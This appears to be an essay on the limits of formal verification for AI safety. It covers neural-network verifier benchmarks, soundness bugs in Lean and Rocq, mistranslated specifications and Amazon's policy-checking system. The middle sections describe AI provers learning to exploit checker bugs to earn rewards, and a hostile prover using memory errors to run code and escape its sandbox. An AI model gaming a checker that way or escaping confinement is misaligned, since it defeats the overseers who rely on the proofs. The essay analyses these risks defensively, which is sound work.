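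Verifying a network matters when the network steers an aircraft directly or serves as the barrier function in a safety certificate. Researchers most often try to prove robustness, which means that small changes to one particular input can't change the network's answer.

Suppose a tiny network looks at two pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. It calculates their sum and their difference (the left pixel minus the right), replaces any negative result with 0, and then computes

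score = sum − difference − 0.25.

A positive score means "stop sign". For a left pixel of 0.6 and a right pixel of 0.3, the score is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.35. A verifier has to determine whether changing each pixel by up to 0.1 could make the score negative.

The sum must lie between 0.7 and 1.1, and the difference between 0.1 and 0.5. The score is therefore at least 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.25 = −0.05, which isn't good enough. But this bound is too pessimistic, because it combines a sum that requires a left pixel of 0.5 with a difference that requires a left pixel of 0.7. The verifier can split the problem:

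- left pixel from 0.5 to 0.6: score at least 0.7 − 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.05
- left pixel from 0.6 to 0.7: score at least 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.05

The score is positive in both cases, so the network is robust around this image. The best verifiers also combine bounds and splitting, but with much tighter bounds. The number of cases grows quickly with splitting, and twenty rounds can produce more than a million.

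### How large a network the verifiers can handle

Each year researchers test neural network verifiers on a shared set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding an input that violates it in the other 1,182.

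| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | all 12 settled |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | all 186 settled |
| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 settled |
| Image generators, each joined to a network that checks the image | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 settled |

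The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Mistral AI's recent language model, Mistral Large 4, has about 1.05 trillion, roughly 7,600 times as many. Language models are also harder to verify because they use the transformer design. The competition's benchmark for transformers that classify images uses two models that its designers deliberately made shallow and narrow, with at most 76,000 parameters each.

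The properties that can be proved are also narrow. In one set of problems, α,β-CROWN could prove an image classifier correct and robust on 66% of test images when each pixel might change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, the figure was 35%. Neither result covers a photograph of the same object taken from another angle.

The competition's language test shows how much a proof can leave out. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters sorts the lists, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The verifiers check only the classifier. They try to prove that it gives the right answer everywhere in a box drawn around known rewordings of a sentence, but a new rewording may fall outside the box.

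Hatfield-Dodds warns that a proof is irrelevant if it treats a computer's rounded arithmetic as exact. Organisers of competitions for verification tools also take rounding seriously. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the property only within a small tolerance, so two tools could in principle give contradictory answers and both get credit. Under the 2026 rules, a borderline counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. His conclusion is still too sweeping, because at least one tool, PyRAT, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

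A verifier can also have bugs. The organisers recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools, including one for the winner. They hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check.

AI is already helping to build these tools. Two researchers created Vibecheck in two months using Anthropic's coding assistant. It came second with 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it. This supports the view that AI will make verification less work. But extending verification to large language models would take much more than that, and nobody has formally defined the behaviour that people most want to rule out in those models.

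### Where the sceptics would use proofs

Dickson wants more work like PropCheck. Verified software could make power stations and water treatment plants less likely to fail because of bugs. Self-driving cars could check proofs about their approximate models of the road while driving, and he expects such improvements to help save thousands of lives a year. He wouldn't call this a guarantee that a car will never crash, and he thinks researchers must look beyond formal verification to protect against the worst dangers of AI.

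Hatfield-Dodds would include proofs in a portfolio of safety methods. He broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but doubts that ordinary code can match machine learning at what machine learning does best. He therefore thinks people will still need ways to manage the risks of learned systems. He would rather start that work by listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen.

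Max von Hippel's *Proofs, Not Prayers* is more enthusiastic but divides the work in much the same way. Von Hippel has a doctorate in formal methods and a commercial interest in the subject, having co-founded a company that translates requirements into formal statements. He would have an AI write a program and prove that the program has no vulnerabilities or unintended behaviour, and use formal rules to limit which files and services an AI agent can reach. He accepts that this costs more than having no safety system, and that it wouldn't stop a model from teaching someone to make a chemical weapon.

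## Whether the proof checker itself can be trusted

The sceptics mostly attack the premises of a safety proof and accept that a checked proof connects those premises to its conclusion. But this is only true if the checker works, and a checker is a program that can have bugs. In July 2026, the computer scientist Ramana Kumar produced a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, with help from AI. According to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, both Lean and nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it. The disproof was invalid because it relied on a bug in Lean's kernel.

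A soundness bug is a flaw that lets a proof checker accept an invalid proof. Anyone who can use one to prove a contradiction can then prove any statement, because every statement follows from a contradiction. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a report on a large collaboration in algebra that used Lean, describes such bugs as rare but not unknown.

### How a kernel protects the rest of the system

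Paulson (2017), in *Computational Logic*, describes an approach pioneered by Robin Milner that lets users write their own proof-finding programs without risking correctness. "Theorem" is a type of data that only the kernel can create, and the kernel has one function for each inference rule. For example, one function takes the theorems "A" and "if A then B" and returns the theorem "B". A user's program can call these functions in any order, but the programming language gives it no other way to make a theorem.

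Isabelle and HOL Light normally keep no complete record of a proof, so anyone who doubts a proof has to run it again in the same system. Lean and Rocq (called Coq until 2025) produce a full record of the proof, called a proof object, which the kernel checks and a separate program can check again. *Metamath Zero* always runs the checker as a separate process, so the operating system protects it from the rest of the proof assistant.

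| System | Approximate size of kernel | Keeps proof objects | Axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | several hundred lines | no | three |
| Isabelle | several thousand lines | not by default | a similar set, in its usual logic |
| Lean | 5,000 lines | yes | three standard ones, and users can add more |
| Rocq | tens of thousands of lines | yes | none beyond its basic logic unless users add them |

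HOL Light's kernel is small partly because its logic is simple. Lean and Rocq build recursive structures such as lists and trees into their kernels, whereas HOL Light derives them outside its kernel from simpler principles. Rocq's kernel also has three evaluators for calculations inside proofs, and two of them are designed for speed. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) describes these two as complex and notes that they have had a number of critical bugs.

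The line counts leave out the compiler, operating system and processor that users of all four systems also rely on, as well as the code that reads and displays statements. *QED at Large* reports a demonstration that printing and parsing in current proof assistants can mislead readers about what a theorem states. In *who watches the watchers* (April 2026), kirancodes reported a memory bug in Lean's runtime, the support code that compiled Lean programs use. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 released up to then.

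### The record

Rocq, formerly called Coq, has the best-documented history of critical bugs. Its official list covers stable releases from version 8.0 to 8.20, about twenty years, and has 49 repaired bugs and six open ones. Not all of them would let someone prove a contradiction. Some are in library axioms or in the command that lists a proof's assumptions. Of the 49 repaired bugs, 19 are listed under the evaluators.

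Rocq's developers found most of these bugs, sometimes while investigating a different fault. One found a bug by running coqchk, Rocq's separate checker, on a large library of mathematics.

Bugs that ordinary use triggers tend not to last. One, which made any calculation with very large numbers wrong on 32-bit machines, affected only three releases. By contrast, a bug in Rocq's system for preventing circular definitions stayed in the code from May 2006 until August 2019. The developers rated the risk of triggering it by accident as moderate, and coqchk had the same bug.

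More errors have appeared since that list. The Rocq Prover (2025) release notes for version 9.1 report a fix for a guard checker error that led to contradictions. The guard checker makes sure that recursive definitions terminate. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint* describes another guard checker bug, which affected every version before 9.2.0. Red Hat tracked another kernel bug that remained in 9.2.0, and closed its report in October 2026 after the fix reached Fedora, its community version of Linux.

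Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) states that nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its release history, but that some appeared in Lean 4 as developers extended the kernel. Isabelle and HOL Light have had soundness bugs too, despite their simpler kernels.

None of these bugs seems to have invalidated a published theorem. In *Talk on Formal Verification*, Carneiro (2016) quotes Lawrence Paulson, one of Isabelle's creators, as saying that he knew of no published machine proof whose theorem had turned out to be false. The later bug reports for Rocq and Lean include no such case either. In a mailing-list discussion with Schmalz, Kumar and colleagues, Paulson said he had never seen a soundness bug spoil a piece of work, although he had seen unrealistic models and incorrect axioms spoil many.

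That is reassuring about proofs written by people who wanted to know the truth. They had no reason to look for bugs in the checker, and they would have reported any they came across that proved something absurd.

### What happened when AI started looking

Lean's developers repaired an unusual number of soundness bugs in the summer of 2026:

- **22 July.** Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.1 describe a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs.
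- **28 July.** Lean's notes for version 4.32.2 cover the bug behind the Collatz "disproof". This one did affect comparator.
- **10 August.** Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 list five repaired soundness bugs, including the two above, and a possible sixth. Two of the five affected people who used comparator without an external checker.
- **9 September.** Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw that made Lean appear to accept a nonsensical proof of that theorem. The security company's researchers found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The flaw was outside the kernel, in a function that handles text, and a repair was ready in the next version.

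*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted by skybrian, excerpts a postmortem by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean. Kumar published the false Collatz proof on 25 July. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and Lean's developers posted a repair within an hour. The checker nanoda had also accepted the proof. It did not share Lean's bug, but the version used was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which nanoda's developers had just repaired. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

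One of Lean's developers, Joachim Breitner, suggested another explanation, that AI models had recently become strong enough to find the bug in Lean. If he is right, the summer's reports are partly good news, because the bugs already existed and Lean's kernel is safer without them. But people can use the same models to search for the remaining bugs, and not everyone who finds one will report it.

### Why a rare bug matters more with a strong prover

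Suppose people give a proof oracle conjectures of which half are true. It finds a genuine proof for 10% of the true ones and, because of a bug, an acceptable false proof for a share *s* of the false ones. The probability that an accepted conjecture is false is then

0.5*s* / (0.5*s* + 0.5 × 0.1) = *s* / (*s* + 0.1).

A prover that meets the bug only by chance might have an *s* of one in a million, in which case about one accepted conjecture in 100,000 is false. If the prover searches well enough to raise *s* to 1%, then 9% of accepted conjectures are false. If it finds a proof of a contradiction, it can get any conjecture accepted, so acceptance provides no evidence that a conjecture is true.

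Even a prover that isn't hostile can learn to exploit a bug in the checker. Developers train some AI provers by rewarding accepted proofs, and a false proof that the checker accepts earns the same reward as a valid one. The danger is greatest for false conjectures and very hard ones, because the search for a valid proof fails and exploiting the bug is the only way left to earn the reward.

Several entries in Rocq's list are memory errors that might let a hostile prover use a specially made proof or file to run its own code on the checking machine, which would be worse than proving a falsehood. The Zermelo-Fraenkel oracle could use such an error to escape its box. Another weakness of Alice's design is that it destroys the verifier after one use and nobody reads the proof. People recognised the Collatz "disproof" as false because they could examine it. Alice would do better to keep each proof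 sealed inside the box, so that other checkers, or a repaired version of the same one, could test it later.

### When two checkers are better than one

According to de Moura's slides on the history of Lean, one of his original aims was to make independent checkers easy to write, which is why he wanted a minimal kernel. People have since written checkers in many languages, including COBOL and TeX. In a June presentation, Lean (2026) argued that disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither kernel would catch alone.

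For two checkers A and B, and a false proof,

P(both accept it) = P(A accepts it) × P(B accepts it, given that A does).

If two proof checkers, A and B, each accept one false proof in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will accept one false proof in a million. But if B also accepts half of the false proofs that A accepts, both will accept one in 2,000, so adding B only halves the risk.

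Shared code is one reason checkers have the same errors. Lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, had the same bug as the official kernel in the Collatz case because its author had copied that part of the design. For 32 of the 49 repaired bugs in Rocq's list, the entry is clear on whether coqchk had the same fault. Coqchk had it in nine of these cases, and in most of the other 23 it was unaffected only because it leaves out the two fast evaluators.

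Separately written programs can also make the same mistakes. The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that tests checkers for Lean, ran 36 builds on 97 invalid proofs in November 2026. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97, but nine builds accepted at least one. A checker called nanoclo accepted two of the invalid proofs and another, lazylean, accepted three, including both of nanoclo's. If their errors had been independent, the chance of this would have been

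3/97 × 2/96 = 1 in 1,552.

This pair is an extreme example, but checkers from two other projects also failed to reject one of the two proofs. Some parts of Lean's logic are evidently easy to get wrong.

Even independent checkers give less protection against a strong prover, because it searches for a single false proof that gets past both instead of submitting false proofs at random. The one-in-a-million figure therefore doesn't apply to it. Suppose each checker has a 10% chance of containing a bug that the prover can find and use. If the bugs are independent, there is a 1% chance that both checkers contain one, and the prover may then be able to combine the two bugs in one proof, as the Collatz "disproof" did. With a third independent checker, the chance that all three contain such a bug would be 0.1%.

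Running a second checker is still a large improvement for little effort. The official kernel takes 34 minutes to check Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and the fastest checker that rejected all 97 invalid proofs takes about one minute. There is little reason to check an important proof with only one checker, or to use an old version of the second.

### Listing the axioms and verifying the checker

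A perfect kernel will still accept a worthless proof if the prover has added a false axiom. Proof assistants can therefore list every axiom a theorem depends on. For example, *Revisiting Soundness for Occurrence Typing, Semantically* (2026), a paper about programming languages, includes about 3,600 lines of Lean that began as a draft by Claude Fable 5. The paper reports that its results rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. LeanParanoia, an auditing tool, also flags proofs that rely on the result of compiled code, since accepting them requires trusting Lean's compiler as well.

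The listing command can have bugs too. In two of the six open entries in Rocq's bug list, the command fails to report that somebody has switched off a safety check. Coqchk rejects the files in both cases, so it is worth running as well. *Requirements on the Use of Coq in the Context of Common Criteria*, from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, sets out how to configure Coq so that its kernel stays consistent.

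The most ambitious defence is to prove that the checker is correct. Carneiro had proved on paper that Lean's logic is consistent if a strengthened version of standard set theory is, but this doesn't rule out mistakes in the kernel's code. His lean4lean project set out to verify a working checker, but the verification was still incomplete in 2024. Participants in the Isabelle discussion mention Milawa, a prover that verified its own extensions and ran on a verified runtime called Jitawa. Verification can't remove every assumption, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. But it can replace trust in thousands of lines of code with trust in a short definition of the logic, a set of axioms and a processor.

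### What would settle the question

Researchers could test current checkers by offering a large reward for a proof of a contradiction that several up-to-date, independently written kernels all accept. They would give the contestants the best available AI and publish how much searching it did. If bugs kept turning up at the rate of July 2026, nobody should rely on these checkers against a hostile prover. If a long search found nothing, that would be good evidence that the checkers are reliable against provers of the same ability, but much weaker evidence that they are reliable against a far more capable one.

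To be confident about such a prover, people would need a checker that handles a logic as rich as Lean's and has been proved correct down to its machine code. Several unrelated checkers would also have to accept that correctness proof. The hardware could still fail, but engineers could run the checker on different makes of processor and compare the results.

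## Whether the formal statement says what the user meant

Even a flawless checker establishes only the formal statement that someone gives it. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0, and

n − (n + 1) = 0

is a theorem for every natural number n. Lean needs some convention of this kind because its functions must return a result for every input. But an engineer who stores the level of a water tank as a natural number can now prove that the level never falls below zero, however much customers draw. The proof is correct, and the tank can still run dry.

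Such conventions can also turn a true statement into a false one. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI's translation of a textbook statement that any nonempty set of invertible matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity, the matrix that plays the role of the number 1. The AI left out the word "invertible". Lean's mathematical library gives every matrix without an inverse the "inverse" 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets both conditions but does not contain the identity. Three human reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

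A theorem is vacuous if it holds only because its hypotheses contradict each other. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, take an example from a benchmark called FaithformBench. Its designers asked the AI translator Kimina to formalise a deliberately wrong step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right value is 9 × 5 = 45. Kimina declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible hypothesis, so Lean would accept a proof that 3ˣ⁺² is 51 or a proof that it is 52.

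The same mistake could ruin a safety certificate. If the tank's engineers swapped the limits on demand and wrote 50 ≤ demand ≤ 20, they could prove any controller safe.

A proof checker can't catch a mismatch between the formal statement and what the user meant, so whoever writes the statement is part of the trusted base. If a language model writes it, the trusted base again contains a large neural network.

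### How often AI translates mathematics faithfully

A Lean statement "compiles" if it obeys the language's grammar and doesn't mix incompatible kinds of object. Zhang and colleagues measured how many compiling translations also had the right meaning. They took 227 statements from four university textbooks and asked AI systems to write each one in Lean. Because a statement can have several correct Lean versions, they had no answer key. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models from different companies each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

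| System | Compiled | Accepted as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with search, a drafting tool and Lean's error messages | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

(For the last two systems, GPT-5.2 was the only judge.)

Human experts mostly agreed with the judges when they accepted a translation, but were less sure about the rejections. The judges rejected 67 compiling translations from GPT-5.2 with tools. A majority of the experts confirmed 54 of these as errors, nearly a quarter of all 227 statements.

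Lean's error messages seem to be partly responsible for translations that compile but have the wrong meaning. A model that keeps editing a statement until it compiles can change its meaning. Giving GPT-5.2 those messages and no other tool raised the number of translations that compiled from 54 to 203, and the number accepted from 45 to 127. But the number that compiled with the wrong meaning, according to the judges, also rose, from 9 to 76.

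The newest models do much better. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, rejected 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 that had compiled. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed these rejections and classified only four as translation errors. They attributed the other 50 to mistakes by GPT-5.2, faulty textbook statements, or both. This suggests that the newest models rarely mistranslate university textbooks. However, Opus 5.5 was reviewing some of its own work, nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, and both translating models may have seen the textbooks in training.

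As translators improve, an automatic judge becomes less useful for finding their errors. Suppose it rejects 10% of good translations and accepts 10% of bad ones. If 30% of the translations are bad, 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 1% are bad, 8% are correct, and people who follow up the rejections will mostly read good translations.

Judges can also be too lenient. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reports that a language model marked 97% of one system's translations of competition problems correct, while Lean experts marked 66% correct. The system had up to 128 attempts at each problem, and the experts read only the first translation that compiled. In many cases the model had dismissed a small discrepancy that changed the meaning of the problem.

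Sometimes the original statement is at fault. Zhang and colleagues flagged 18 of their 227 statements because they were false as written or had lost context when taken from the textbook. A translator can then either copy the mistake or correct it without telling anyone, and it isn't obvious which is faithful.

Large projects rely on automatic judges because people can't read everything. In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Other AIs did most of the checking that the translations kept the original meaning. For one of the books, Meta's paper claimed that the project had formalised 56% of the target statements, but *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) quotes a critic's verdict that the accurate share was 0%. The two sides evidently had different standards. Lean could not settle the argument, because all of Meta's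 45,000 declarations had passed its checks.

The paper's title refers to OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result. A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can compare the formal statement and its definitions with the official problem. A mathematician who wants to learn from the written proof has to check it separately, because Lean checked only the formal proof.

#### Why hard problems make mistranslations worse

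Suppose 1% of the statements given to a proof oracle are accidentally vacuous and the other 99% are faithful translations of very hard conjectures. The oracle proves all of the vacuous ones, because they are easy, and 2% of the faithful ones. The share of its proofs that are worthless is then

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.34.

Even if a translator turns users' questions into formal statements correctly 99% of the time, a third of the statements the oracle proves can be mistranslations. An AI that also writes the formal statements, and is rewarded for every accepted proof, has an incentive to produce more provable mistranslations.

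### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services sells a system that applies logic to ordinary language. Its Automated Reasoning checks compare a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy, such as an airline's rules on refunds. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain how it works:

1. Language models translate the policy into logical rules, which the company's experts can inspect and correct.
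2. When the chatbot answers a customer, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion.
3. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together, compares the three translations. By default, the system goes on only if all three agree.
4. The solver checks the conclusion against the rules. It returns "valid" if the conclusion follows, "invalid" if the rules exclude it, "satisfiable" if it could be true or false, and "impossible" if the premises contradict the rules.

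In their main example, a senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit a park in the low season, and the chatbot says no. The low-season price is $37.50. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, which makes $32.50, or $35.75 with 10% tax, 35 cents more than she has. But visitors can also buy credits at 60 cents each, in multiples of five, and use each one as a dollar towards up to half the fee. Using credits limits the discount to 25%, so the fee rises to $38.125. Fifteen credits cost $9 and leave $23.125 to pay in cash. The total with tax is $35.34, which she can afford.

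Two Claude models from 2025 accepted the chatbot's "no" as valid. The solver found the way to get in using credits and returned "satisfiable", which blocked the answer. That verdict doesn't quite fit the question, though. The visitor wanted to know whether there was any way to get in, so "no" is false. The formal version treats her use of credits as an unknown fact instead of a choice she can make, so "no" counts as possibly true. The mismatch does no harm here because either verdict would block the answer.

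### What 99% soundness means

An and colleagues report that the system exceeds 99% soundness. In logic, rules are either sound or not, but Amazon uses the word for a rate:

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved / all answers checked).

The researchers measured this using an existing set of questions and answers about 59 policy documents. They kept 377 correct answers and made most of the 186 faulty ones by altering correct answers, for example by removing a necessary condition. They ran each of the 563 items three times, which gave 1,689 decisions. Nobody corrected the translated policies beforehand.

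| Method | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Soundness | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, all three translations agree | 10 | 99.4% | 169 (14.9%) |
| Amazon, two of three agree | 14 | 99.2% | 191 (16.9%) |
| Amazon, one translation | 27 | 98.4% | 317 (28.0%) |
| Language models as judges, with no solver | 30 | 98.2% | 366 (32.4%) |
| Approving nothing | 0 | 100% | 0 |

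The last row follows from the definition, and An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstaining. At the setting that produced the 99.4% figure, the system left 85% of the correct answers unapproved.

A customer who receives an approved answer would want to know how likely it is to be wrong. The system approved 179 answers, of which 10 (5.6%) were wrong. For the language models without a solver, 7.6% of approved answers were wrong, but they approved more than twice as many correct answers. On this test, then, logic made an approval only slightly more reliable. An and colleagues instead prefer to measure how often any given request leads to a wrong approval, because that is what their customers, who run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day, want to know.

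The redundant translations are of limited help partly because they cover only the customer's exchange. If the system has misread the policy, all three translators use the same faulty rules.

Experts can correct those rules. In a small study of Ryanair's refund policy, their corrections raised the number of correct answers the system approved from 11 to 20 out of 44, and reduced the number of faulty answers it approved from 2 to 0 out of 18. The corrections took several hours for this one policy. With only 18 faulty answers in the test, a system that wrongly approved 15% of such answers on average would still approve none of them about one time in 20. The experts had also used some of the test questions while making their corrections.

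The policy had a problem like the one in the vacuous theorem. An early sentence says that passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and a later section makes an exception for passengers the airline refused to board. The system translated both as strict rules. For a passenger who was refused boarding, the rules imply both "refund" and "no refund", so a solver that only checked whether the conclusion followed would approve either answer. Amazon's system first checks whether the premises contradict the rules, so it returned "impossible".

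Companies can also let the chatbot revise a rejected answer using the solver's explanation. With policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. Repeated attempts make it more likely that an error in the rules will let a wrong answer through, but An and colleagues found some evidence that the system resists this. Their main dataset included 14 questions that the documents couldn't answer. After up to ten revisions, Amazon's system had approved an answer to one of them, while the other methods had approved answers to between 9 and 14.

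#### Small errors add up

Suppose an answer depends on 50 translated rules, each of which is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that all 50 are right is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

Amazon's system turned one 274-page document into 1,467 rules. If each rule had a 99% chance of being translated correctly, independently of the others, the chance that all of them were correct would be about 1 in 2.5 million. High accuracy on each rule therefore doesn't justify calling the whole translation correct. A policy with errors can still be useful, though, because most answers depend on only a few rules.

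### Where verified software has failed

Software has the longest record of people using systems that come with proofs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang and colleagues tested whether compilers translated randomly generated programs correctly, and found more than 325 bugs. CompCert, a compiler whose core has a machine-checked proof, also had a few, but only in parts the proof didn't cover. In about six years of processor time, they found no wrong translation by the verified core.

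*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run on several computers at once, and found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or return wrong results. None was in the verified protocols. Most occurred where verified code interacted with the operating system or the network, which didn't behave as the proofs assumed. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools.

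Both studies are good evidence that proofs work where they apply. They also suggest looking for the remaining bugs where the proof's coverage ends, and more recent experience supports this. Testing a verified compression program with a large number of inputs exposed the memory bug in Lean's runtime, as kirancodes.me reports. According to Inc. Russia, Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis, said his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found further flaws in the code with its own tests.

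### Proofs about 123 open-source libraries

Until recently, few projects had the resources for such proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its researchers and the verification company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or running programs on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs.

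Fuzzing cannot try every input, so Claude turned existing fuzz tests into mathematical specifications and tried to prove that no permitted input would cause a crash. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that it succeeded for 239 entry points (the places where outside data enters a library) and that Rocq checked the proofs. When a bug prevented a proof, Claude repaired the code and wrote a new one.

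The work uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which testers had missed for years. One in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, much more than fuzzers usually try. In another, a counter could fall below its minimum during decompression and make the program write outside its allotted memory. A third let users bypass a restriction on loading files.

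The proofs are about compiled machine code, so they do not depend on the compiler or on an AI's summary of the source code. But they cover only particular properties and inputs, and they rest on particular assumptions. They apply to single-threaded programs on a RISC-V processor, with all libraries built in, under a mathematical model of Linux. Most computers people use have other processors and run many threads at once.

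The main property was also unusually easy to specify. "Does not crash" means much the same thing for every program, and fuzz tests already showed how to call the libraries. But the property does not require correct output, so an image decoder that turned every picture upside down would satisfy it. Keles (2026), who is very optimistic about the field, points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified", and says the phrase alone gives him little confidence in a system.

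Anthropic's later tests on logic bugs, which break rules particular to one program, suggest how much a specification helps. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 old versions of four programs with 21 known bugs. When it had to work out the rules from the source code, it found 8 of the bugs by writing informal correctness proofs and 11 by reviewing the code. When the researchers told it which rule each bug broke, it found all 21 with proofs and 20 with code review. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of a specification, because being told the broken rule also hints at where to look, and a designer who writes specifications in advance doesn't know which rule will matter.

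### The argument that specification is now the bottleneck

Proofs have become cheap. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the Signal messaging protocol in half a day for less than $500, whereas a similar job had taken three specialists five months. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for the company Runtime Verification, argue that the hard part is now deciding what to prove. Their employer sells this kind of expertise, but their examples support the claim.

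Several parts of a program may use the same queue at the same time. Before anyone can prove such a queue correct, someone has to decide whether "correct" means that it never corrupts memory, that items leave in the order they arrived, or that no part of the program can block the others. They also have to specify whether the computer can run out of memory and which operations can interrupt one another. A prover cannot make these choices for the user, because different choices lead to different theorems.

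Tolmach and Klaus distinguish two gaps, the first of which is between a program and its formal model. Researchers asked Claude to model how the database Etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping several computers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the model printed in the original Raft paper, which passed every check but reflected little of Etcd's actual implementation. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for matching the real code. Proofs about machine code largely close this gap, as do verified mechanical translators.

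FaithformBench found that every specially trained formaliser it tested sometimes turned a false claim into a provable one, as Kimina did. The formalisers that were best at translating correct statements did this most often. This is a serious problem for anyone using an oracle to find out whether a claim is true, since the formaliser may replace a false claim with a true one without warning. The other gap is between the specification and what people want, and no translator can close it.

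Cade Metz of The New York Times says that even careful designers can't anticipate everything that will happen once people use a program (Metz, in *Cyber Defence*). June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that AI-written specifications may give developers a false sense of security.

### Reading the specification

Reviewing a formal statement doesn't require reading its proof, so review can take much less work than the size of the proof suggests. But even a short statement can be hard to review. Expert reviewers disagreed widely about the matrix theorem, which was one line long.

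Better tools can help. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) studies the rules that determine who may use which files in a cloud service. Its tool calculates exactly which requests a policy allows and has a language model describe them in simpler terms. It then counts how many requests the description gets right, and uses the exact version if the description isn't close enough. In a user study, this raised people's accuracy on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change from 39% without the tool to 93% with it.

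### Testing the specification

People can also test a specification by working out what should follow from it. A tank that holds 30 litres cannot supply 50, so if an engineer tries those numbers and gets a level of 0 with no shortage, they will immediately discover the problem with subtraction. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) describes an automated version that checks a formal statement's consequences instead of its wording. For an executable model of a program, Tolmach and Klaus suggest running the model and the program on the same random inputs and comparing the results.

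Vacuous statements are easier to catch. The user can ask the prover to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone, or ask for one example that satisfies them all. If the hypotheses require a demand to be both at least 50 and at most 20, no such example exists. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses similar checks in a system that turns an AI agent's written instructions into enforceable rules. A program looks for contradictory and vacuous rules, and a language model then judges whether the remaining rules match the instructions.

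These tests are reliable only if their expected results match what the user meant. If the same AI writes the specification and the tests, it may misread the request in the same way both times, so the expected results should come from someone who hasn't seen the formal version.

### Keeping several readings

Some sentences have more than one correct translation. "Every inspector checked a valve" may mean that they all checked the same valve or that each checked a different one. *FOL-Proof* (2026) describes a method that uses fixed linguistic rules to work out which readings a sentence allows, then uses a solver to check whether an AI's translation is equivalent to one of them. This catches translations that match none of the allowed readings, without relying on a language model's judgment. It can't determine which allowed reading the speaker had in mind.

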